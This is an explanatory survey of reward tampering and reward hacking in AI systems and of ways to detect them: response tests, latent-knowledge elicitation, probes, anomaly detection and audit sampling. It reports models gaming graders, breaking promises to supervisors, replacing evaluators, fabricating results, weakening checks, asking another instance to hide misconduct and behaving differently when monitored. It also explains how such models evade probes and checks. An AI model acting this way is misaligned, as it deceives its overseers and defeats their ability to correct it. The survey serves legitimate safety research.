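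Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A commenter pointed out that misalignment was low on all but one of the tests, and that the prompt inviting the model to hack gave the highest average rate of misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result. The error bars were wide, so this is a reason for caution about inoculation prompting but doesn't refute it.

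Ordinary training can teach models to tamper. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes built into four small games without being told to. One loophole allowed reward tampering and another allowed self-evaluation.

### Does training make a model seek reward?

A model can cheat without thinking about reward at all. For example, it might have learned to skip difficult tests because training rewarded doing so. *Reward-seeking*, as Højmark and colleagues define it, means that the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Turner doubts that reward has to become a model's goal, and this definition makes it possible to test whether it has in particular models.

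Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested o3 at several points in a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. To make the model believe a claim about what its grader wanted, they trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that took the claim for granted. If they had just told the model, it might not have believed them or might have realised that this was a test.

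One such belief isn't enough. If the model learns that its grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have assumed that users like the style too. The researchers therefore set the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when users prefer *f*)

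The gap should be negative for a model that serves its users, near zero for one that ignores both parties, and positive for a reward-seeker. The method passed a check on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. It also picked out a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to reward hack. That version had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

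For o3, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties stayed fairly flat. The most striking test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
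|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. By the late stage, its honesty depended largely on which of the two behaviours it believed the grader would reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

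This is strong evidence that one training run produced something like a desire for reward, but the result may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect, though this was a course project on a different model. The two results would be consistent if reward-seeking appears only after longer or more varied training, but the failure to replicate doesn't establish that.

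Recent theory gives reasons to expect variety to matter. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning spreads traits that the reward doesn't target. Their formalism recovers the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

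Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, and training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success. The share that includes this reasoning rises to 12/52, or about 23%, after one round, and to about 61% after ten if the success rates stay the same. (Real training algorithms update differently.) Reasoning about the grader would spread in the same way if it didn't help but tended to occur alongside something that did. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models, the researchers' estimates of how traits would change closely tracked the actual changes.

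OpenAI found a harmless example. According to Rogero, a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. OpenAI then trained newer models on some of the resulting answers, and several of those models kept mentioning such creatures.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every kind of task, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can benefit from 100 of those updates, or from only ten if there are a hundred kinds. Working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 1,000 in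 either case. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very rare.

A model that seeks reward needs accurate information about what the grader will check, which favours tampering that leaves its perception intact. The model can still be wrong about the grader. OpenAI describes models that correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that they will score well by following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

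A high score also doesn't always mean that a model is seeking reward. When Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text versions of the safety grids, the observed reward rose but the hidden score didn't improve, and sometimes got worse. They attribute this to poor exploration, since the models settled on the first strategy that produced reward and never found the safer one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the score-chasing of current models "still somewhat incoherent", but argues that it increasingly looks like a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation.

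### When a model's own words become its evidence

A language model writes into the same context that it reads from. If it writes something false, the falsehood stays in that context at every later step, next to the user's instructions and the real output of its tools.

Ortega and colleagues explained why a model might believe it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) imagines two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. As a spectator, the model is right to take the expert's choice as evidence. Then it has to choose a box itself, without being able to see where the prize is. It picks one at random and treats the choice as if the expert had made it:

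P(prize in box 1 | the expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | the model opens box 1) = 1/2

The deluded model uses the value 1 for its own choice, so it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it opens. Treating its own actions as *interventions*, which can change what happens next but are not evidence about what was already true, corrects this error. To do that, the model needs information about which facts the expert's choices depended on.

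In a simulation of the mistake's effects, the model, which didn't know which slot machine was best, imitated an expert at choosing among them. When it took its own past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one run, it played the same inferior machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs can only illustrate the point, but the argument about the boxes doesn't depend on them.

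Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, and reward plays no part in it. The model learned from people who had information it lacks, and it treats its own sentences as if they were as reliable as theirs.

The same thing could happen to a coding agent. In a careful programmer's log, "all tests pass" normally comes after a test run. A model that has learned from such logs might write that sentence without running the tests, then take it as a report of a real run. It might invent a tool's output in the same way. A false entry in a notes file can mislead the agent days later, and a summary can turn "I edited the tests so that they pass" into "the tests pass". If each summary had a 2% chance of losing the fact that the tests were edited, the chance of losing it over ten summaries would be about 18%.

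Tampering that leaves a model's perception intact can become blinding when a summary omits it. When o3 replaced the evaluator in the programming contest, its script also printed an accuracy of 1.0. A model that can see the script has evidence that this figure is worthless, but a later instance that receives only the figure has no reason to doubt it, much as a self-improving agent can inherit a rigged measurement from an earlier version.

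Reports from 2026 show that models have produced false records. R&D World quotes OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, which acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results". Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the nonprofit Transluce, which found that agents often oversold their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case. METR reports that OpenAI told it about attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another instance to conceal evidence of misconduct.

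These findings concern what models tell people and other models. They don't measure how often a model later acts on its own false record, which would make it blind. To measure that, researchers could copy an agent's context just after it writes a false note, correct the note in one copy, let the agent continue from each, and compare what it does. If it behaves the same way in both, it either knew the truth or didn't need it for what it did next.

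### Telling error from incentive

A false record counts as blinding tampering, rather than a simple mistake, only if it earns reward. One way to check is to change what earns reward and nothing else. If the falsehood then goes away, the reward was probably driving it; otherwise it is probably an error. Africa and Ting's Honest arrangement, a test of this kind, produced both.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, give a clear example of rewards that encouraged cheating. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. At first they scored each investigation separately, in one version by how alarming it looked and in another by whether the auditor had found a behaviour the researchers had planted. The auditor cheated under both schemes, manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it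 had not established.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge choose the better of two investigations of the same target, and they mixed in targets with nothing to find. In the best version, the trained auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms. Changing the reward removed most of the problem, so the false conclusions did not come only from confusion about what the auditor had seen.

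Other falsehoods look like ordinary mistakes. In one of the text grids, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook a tile marked "I", which could shut it down, for an object to collect, and walked onto it. When the shutdown came, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". Çağatan and Zhao note that the model got a high safety score because of this misunderstanding, since it never tried to avoid the tile. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because training may have instilled the habit. If so, past reward led o3 to a false belief that brought it no reward in this task.

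A model has an incentive to write false records when its grader reads what it writes. Tests that only run the finished program give no reward for a false note, but a judge who reads the whole transcript may reward one that sounds confident. The note can then mislead both the model and the judge, since they rely on the same text. An auditing agent that stops after its report loses nothing by inventing the findings, but an agent that has to build on its notes for another week may lose a great deal. Training will teach that agent to avoid false notes only if the later failures lower its reward.

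## Which kind of tampering is easier to detect

Suppose the household robot has received a reward of ten at every step for a week. Its floors may be clean, or it may have tampered with its reward, either by editing the scoring program, which leaves its sight intact, or by taping a photograph over the one lens it shares with the reward function, which blinds it. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so an auditor needs other evidence. The auditor could watch how the robot behaves when the room changes, or examine what its network represents. Blinding should be easier to detect from behavior, but tampering that leaves sight intact may be easier to detect from the network, because a robot that can still see has an accurate picture of the room for an auditor to find, and a blinded one does not.

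### Why the reward record cannot settle the matter

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, described the problem mathematically. They started from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Their *corrupt-reward decision process* adds a corruption function, C, which turns the true reward in a state *s* into the reward the agent observes:

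observed reward in *s* = C_s(true reward in *s*)

C_s leaves the reward unchanged in states where the reward process works. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward of 1 there, whatever the true reward is.

Suppose the robot observes 0.6 per step for cleaning and 1 for standing in the shower. At least two worlds fit those observations:

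| World | True reward for cleaning | True reward for the shower |
|---|---|---|
| The shower breaks the sensor | 0.6 | 0 |
| The sensor reads too high during cleaning | 0.4 | 1 |

Over ten steps, cleaning earns a true total of 6 in the world with the broken sensor and 4 in the other world. Showering earns 0 in the first and 10 in the second. However the robot divides its time, its totals in the two worlds add up to 10, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. *Regret* is the shortfall from the best possible total in the same world. A robot that always cleans or always showers can have a regret of 6. Spending five steps on each gives a regret of 3 in both worlds, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret.

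The general proof uses the same method. For any world, it constructs a second one by replacing each true reward *r* with 1 − *r* and adjusting the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. No agent can tell the two worlds apart. If designers don't rule out any form of corruption, any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest regret possible.

Everitt and colleagues also considered worlds in which only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible in these worlds. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. After exploring, it settles in the state that looks best, but that state has the lowest true reward in one of the worlds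 that fit its observations.

These theorems concern agents, but they also apply to an auditor who reads the same record. In the model, the agent always observes its state correctly and only the reward is corrupt, so the record accurately shows where the robot went. Falsified observations would make the record even less informative.

The results describe the worst case. A real auditor usually knows enough from sources other than the rewards to rule out some worlds, such as one where the owner wants the robot to spend its day in the shower.

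### How an independent source gets round the problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor fails, so nothing ever contradicts the false reading. The 2017 paper's remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another. For example, a person might carefully evaluate a situation from last week, or the agent might watch an expert's choices. Decoupled approval, the method tested in REALab, separates actions from feedback in a similar way.

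The paper illustrates this with two states, which could be a kitchen and a bathroom. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one room corrupts the feedback it receives there:

| Feedback | What it learns in the kitchen | What it learns in the bathroom | True rewards that fit (kitchen, bathroom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kitchen 0 | Bathroom 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
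| Decoupled | Kitchen 0, bathroom 1 | Kitchen 0, bathroom 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both rooms to be corrupt. More generally, if at most *q* states corrupt the feedback, the agent can learn a state's true reward from one location it knows to be safe, or by majority vote among more than 2*q* locations. For example, if up to two locations may be corrupt, five are enough because at least three will give the correct reward.

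An auditor might use a camera that the robot can't reach as the safe location, or take a vote among several cameras that the robot is unlikely to have corrupted together. The vote is reliable only if *q*, the assumed limit on corruption, is right. A single intrusion could compromise five cameras on one network, and the vote would then confirm the false picture. Everitt and colleagues concede that without some such limit, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where all the feedback is consistently corrupt.

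If an independent photograph shows a filthy floor while the robot receives a reward of ten, that is good evidence that the reward process has failed, but it doesn't show whether the robot knows the floor is dirty.

### Changing one hidden fact

An auditor can run a *response test* to find out what information the robot has about the room. The auditor changes one fact about the room without telling the robot, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the robot's actions change. For example, if the auditor leaves a chair in a doorway, a robot that can see will go round it, but one with a photograph over its only lens will drive into it.

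This test takes few trials if the difference in behaviour is large. Suppose a robot that can see takes a detour in 90% of trials with the chair, while a blinded robot does so in 10%, for unrelated reasons. If the auditor runs ten trials and counts six or more detours as evidence of sight, the chance of misjudging either robot is below 0.2%.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a map from changes in the environment to ways of behaving. A response test compares two points on this map. They cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent able to behave optimally under every such change must have learned how its environment works. Passing one test with a chair shows much less, but passing many varied tests is good evidence of an accurate world model.

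Friedl and colleagues also give an example in which an agent's response depends on its goal. A weather AI answers questions using a station's reports, then learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If another station's readings determine its score, a capable AI will stop repeating the jammed reading and estimate the wind from the remaining measurements. An AI scored on matching the report would have no reason to change its answer, even if it knew about the fault.

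The auditor can use this by changing something that matters to the task but not to a tamperer:

| Hidden change | Honest robot | Tamperer that can see | Blinded tamperer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair in the doorway | Goes round it | Goes round it | Drives into it |
| Fresh mud on the floor | Cleans it | Goes round it | Drives through it |

The chair test exposes a blinded robot, but a robot that tampers with its reward and can still see passes as easily as an honest one. The mud test may expose the robot that can see, unless it suspects a test and cleans up the mud. A blinded robot can't do this because it doesn't know the mud is there.

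A robot can also fail to respond even if it can see. The AIXIjs agent that overwrote its reward could still see, but it would have no reason to go round a chair. The hidden fact therefore has to affect something the agent still pursues, as a threat to its fake reward would. The suspect sensor also has to be the only one that can detect the fact, since a robot with bump sensors may find its way round a chair in the dark.

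A language model's statements can be a poor guide to what it has detected. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested 19 models by altering their answers while they were still writing them. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text, rose in all 19 after the change, but almost none reported that anything had happened. Most lost track of what they were writing or corrected the text without comment, and those that mentioned the oddity attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. The researchers made the changes themselves and no reward was at stake, so this wasn't a test of reward tampering.

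### Asking the network what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem of getting a model to report facts it has worked out but people can't check. Their example is the SmartVault, an AI-controlled building that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera's images so far to predict what the camera will show after a possible series of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

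The predictor has to account for the tampering to get the video right, because if it ignored the trick with the camera, it would predict an empty pedestal. Its internal calculations should therefore contain something that corresponds to the tampering, even though the video does not show it. Christiano and colleagues favour having many sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

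Their alternative is to ask the predictor. Trainers could add a *reporter*, an extra output that draws on the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They could train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- A *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
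- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

When a plan fools the camera, the translator outputs "no" and the simulator outputs "yes". If the trainers ever mislabel a case, training favours the simulator because it reproduces their mistake.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers what amounts to a response test on the reporter, rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the video. Its answers vary a great deal but are no more accurate.

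Friedl and colleagues have since proved that the difficulty is general. Suppose an evaluator gives perfect feedback throughout training but would make a mistake in some situation outside it. A system that predicts the evaluator's verdicts receives exactly as much reward in training as an honest one, so training may produce either. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the system can learn to predict them, every fully capable system will copy the evaluator. The first result shows that training can go wrong, but not how often it will. Both results concern training on behaviour alone, so they do not rule out methods that examine a network's internal workings.

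### Why blinding may be harder to detect from inside

Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. By that definition, a blinded robot can honestly answer that a filthy floor is clean. A method that perfectly reported the robot's beliefs would repeat this error. If the robot could still see, the same method would reveal the dirt. This suggests that evidence from inside the system reverses the order, making tampering that leaves perception intact the easier kind to detect.

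Which kind is easier to detect depends on when the auditor inspects the agent. An agent that plans to cover its lens with a photograph must predict that this will change the image but not the floor. While planning, it therefore represents the truth about the tampering as fully as an agent that tampers without blinding itself. Afterwards, it may remember the photograph and the dirt it last saw. A reporter that draws on the agent's knowledge could then still expose the tampering, but not a leak that started after the lens was covered, because the agent never saw it. A model-free learner that found the trick by chance may never have represented what the trick does.

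Even when tampering leaves an agent's perception intact, inspecting its network may not reveal the true state of the world. If a cleaning robot's network kept counting dirt only because this helped it earn reward, training on a constant reward could erode that ability while the camera still worked.

Researchers could test this argument by training the same robot with one camera and with two, giving it a chance to tamper in each case. They could then use the episodes in which it didn't tamper to train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a fact such as "the floor is dirty" from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. If the argument is right, the probe should keep working after the two-camera robot tampers and fail after the one-camera robot does. Most of the evidence so far comes from models that have the relevant facts in their input, so it applies mainly to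 tampering that leaves perception intact.

### The measurement-tampering datasets of 2023

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, made an early attempt to test such methods. *Measurement tampering*, as they use the term, means interfering with several measurements so that an outcome appears good when it isn't. They built four datasets of texts. Each text comes with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer, which the detector doesn't see in training:

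| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Training examples | Measurement-prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a diamond remain after a piece of code runs? | Shine, hardness and the vault's printed contents | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story make its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | 3,825 | 0.91 |
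| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features that an edited version should have if it does | 5,313 | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of its test cases | 113,560 | 0.80 |

The scores in the table are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These AUROCs measure how well a model predicted whether all the measurements would be positive. They don't measure tampering detection.

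Each dataset has a *trusted* part, made of simple cases in which the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* part in which they may not. The task is to separate real positives from fake positives, in which every measurement is positive but the true answer is no. In one fake positive, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock after other code has overwritten the functions that report the vault's shine and contents.

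Roger and colleagues began with a language model trained to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of turning it into a detector:

- Train a probe on the trusted examples and hope that it has learned the truth and not just the measurements.
- Train a probe to recognise cases with inconsistent measurements, on the theory that they contain signs of tampering.
- Train a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in case the fake positives look the strangest.
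- Remove the information "all measurements are positive" from the activations, then train a probe on what is left.
- Leave some untrusted examples out when training the model's overall prediction, so that it is less likely to rely on signs of tampering.

An agent that tampers with several sensors will sometimes fail with one, and an auditor can learn what tampering looks like from the inconsistent measurements that result. If the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding with each of three sensors independently, it succeeds with all three 73% of the time and with only some of them 27% of the time.

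On the diamond dataset, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. Looking for signs of inconsistent measurements worked best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it also helped on text properties. On function correctness, which is closest to the everyday problem of checking a model's code, no method beat the simplest baselines.

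These were useful first tests, but the researchers wrote the tampering into fixed datasets, so no agent was trying to evade the detectors. In the stories, what counted as the truth was GPT-4's opinion of what would happen. In all four datasets, the model reads a text containing the clues it needs. A blinded version of the diamond test would delete the robber's lines from the code and keep the measurements, leaving little for any probe to find.

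### Looking for unusual activity

Another approach, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, does not require reading the truth. It records a network's activations during normal work and raises an alarm when later activations look unusual. In principle this could catch either kind of tampering, because covering a lens may be as unusual as editing a program. It could miss both if tampering had already begun when the auditor recorded the baseline activations.

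Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained one like "Bob". The detectors learned only from easy Alice questions. They then had to tell Alice questions from Bob questions on harder material with new names. These are the AUROCs for three of the ten tasks:

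| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection was nearly perfect in arithmetic but close to guessing on some other tasks. Detectors scored low on Llama for populations and sentiment even though it had learned the faulty rule for both. The population results are harder to interpret because the correct answer was always "true" for easy Alice questions and never for hard ones.

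In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every odd one used Bob, so detectors could score well by telling the names apart. Adding more names usually made detection harder. A detector of reward tampering could fail in the same way, by learning to recognise the room where the robot tampered during testing.

### Probes for reward hacking and lies

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks more directly at the gap between what a model judges correct and what it expects to earn reward. It fits separate probes for the model's judgment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of the reward the solution will earn, and its reasoning about exploits. The researchers show the model the same solutions at different points in training, so that changes in the probe readings reflect changes in the model.

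These readings could help distinguish the two kinds of tampering. Suppose a coding model has rigged its tests, as o3 did when it replaced an evaluator. If the model still represents its program as broken, the probes should show "incorrect" and "will earn reward". If it no longer does, perhaps because a summary left out the edit, they should show "correct" and "will earn reward", as they would for an honest model. However, the labels used to train these probes come from the model's own answers to questions, so a probe might learn what the model would answer rather than what it has computed.

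*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests whether a monitor can generalise to models it has not seen. The researchers trained the monitor on activations from two versions of a model, one trained only on ordinary tasks and the other only on examples of reward hacking. They then applied it to versions trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. This is a sensible test of whether a monitor can recognise a weaker tendency to hack, but it doesn't test new kinds of hack, because all the examples come from the same collection.

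A monitor must also keep working as the model changes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simple probes, which averaged activations over a whole response or read only its last token, became easy to evade as responses grew longer during training. A probe that learned which parts of the response to weight most heavily remained more effective. Averaging dilutes the evidence, since twenty suspicious tokens make up 10% of a 200-token answer but only 1% of a 2,000-token one. REALab's agent evaded its detector in a comparable way, by moving the blocks a little at a time.

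Lie detectors are suited to catching tamperers that know the truth. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on four open models with data from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. A blinded model that sincerely reports a clean floor is not lying by this definition, so even a perfect lie detector should not flag it. The audit also tests each probe on types of lie that were absent from its training data, which is the right check, but the data cover all three of those types for only one of the four models. The probes average over the reply, so they may be less accurate on long answers.

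Visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and its related testing. This makes reading activations more important.

### How many episodes to check

An auditor who can't read the robot's network can still inspect some of its work independently. Suppose the robot tampers in every episode, the auditor picks 5% of episodes at random, and every check exposes the tampering. The chance of missing it in one episode is 0.95. Over 60 episodes it is

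0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6%. Getting the figure below 1% takes 90 episodes.

This assumes that the robot's behaviour does not depend on being checked. The result also changes quickly if the tampering is rare or the checks are imperfect:

| What the robot does | Chance that a check of a tampered episode exposes it | Chance of missing it over 60 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers in every episode | 100% | 4.6% |
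| Tampers in every episode | 60% | 16% |
| Tampers in one episode in ten, at random | 100% | 74% |
| Tampers except when it recognises a check, which it does half the time | 100% | 22% |
| Tampers except when it recognises a check, which it always does | 100% | 100% |

The assumption that an agent behaves the same whether or not it is being audited is safer for a blinded robot, which can't see the auditor come in, than for one that can see. It is already doubtful for language models. A Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes models that sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were monitored.

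Even an unreliable detector can help an auditor choose which episodes to check. Suppose the robot tampers in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and a probe flags 80% of those along with 20% of the honest ones. That gives 8 true alarms and 198 false ones. The alarms are far too unreliable to act on alone, but a flagged episode is nearly four times as likely to involve tampering as a random one. The auditor should still check some unflagged episodes at random, in case the robot has learned to evade the probe.

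It also helps to choose which episodes to inspect only after they have ended, since the robot can't recognise a check that nobody has scheduled yet. This works for software if there is a record of what happened that the agent can't alter. It works less well in a house, where a robot that can see might remove its photograph from the ceiling camera before anyone comes to look.
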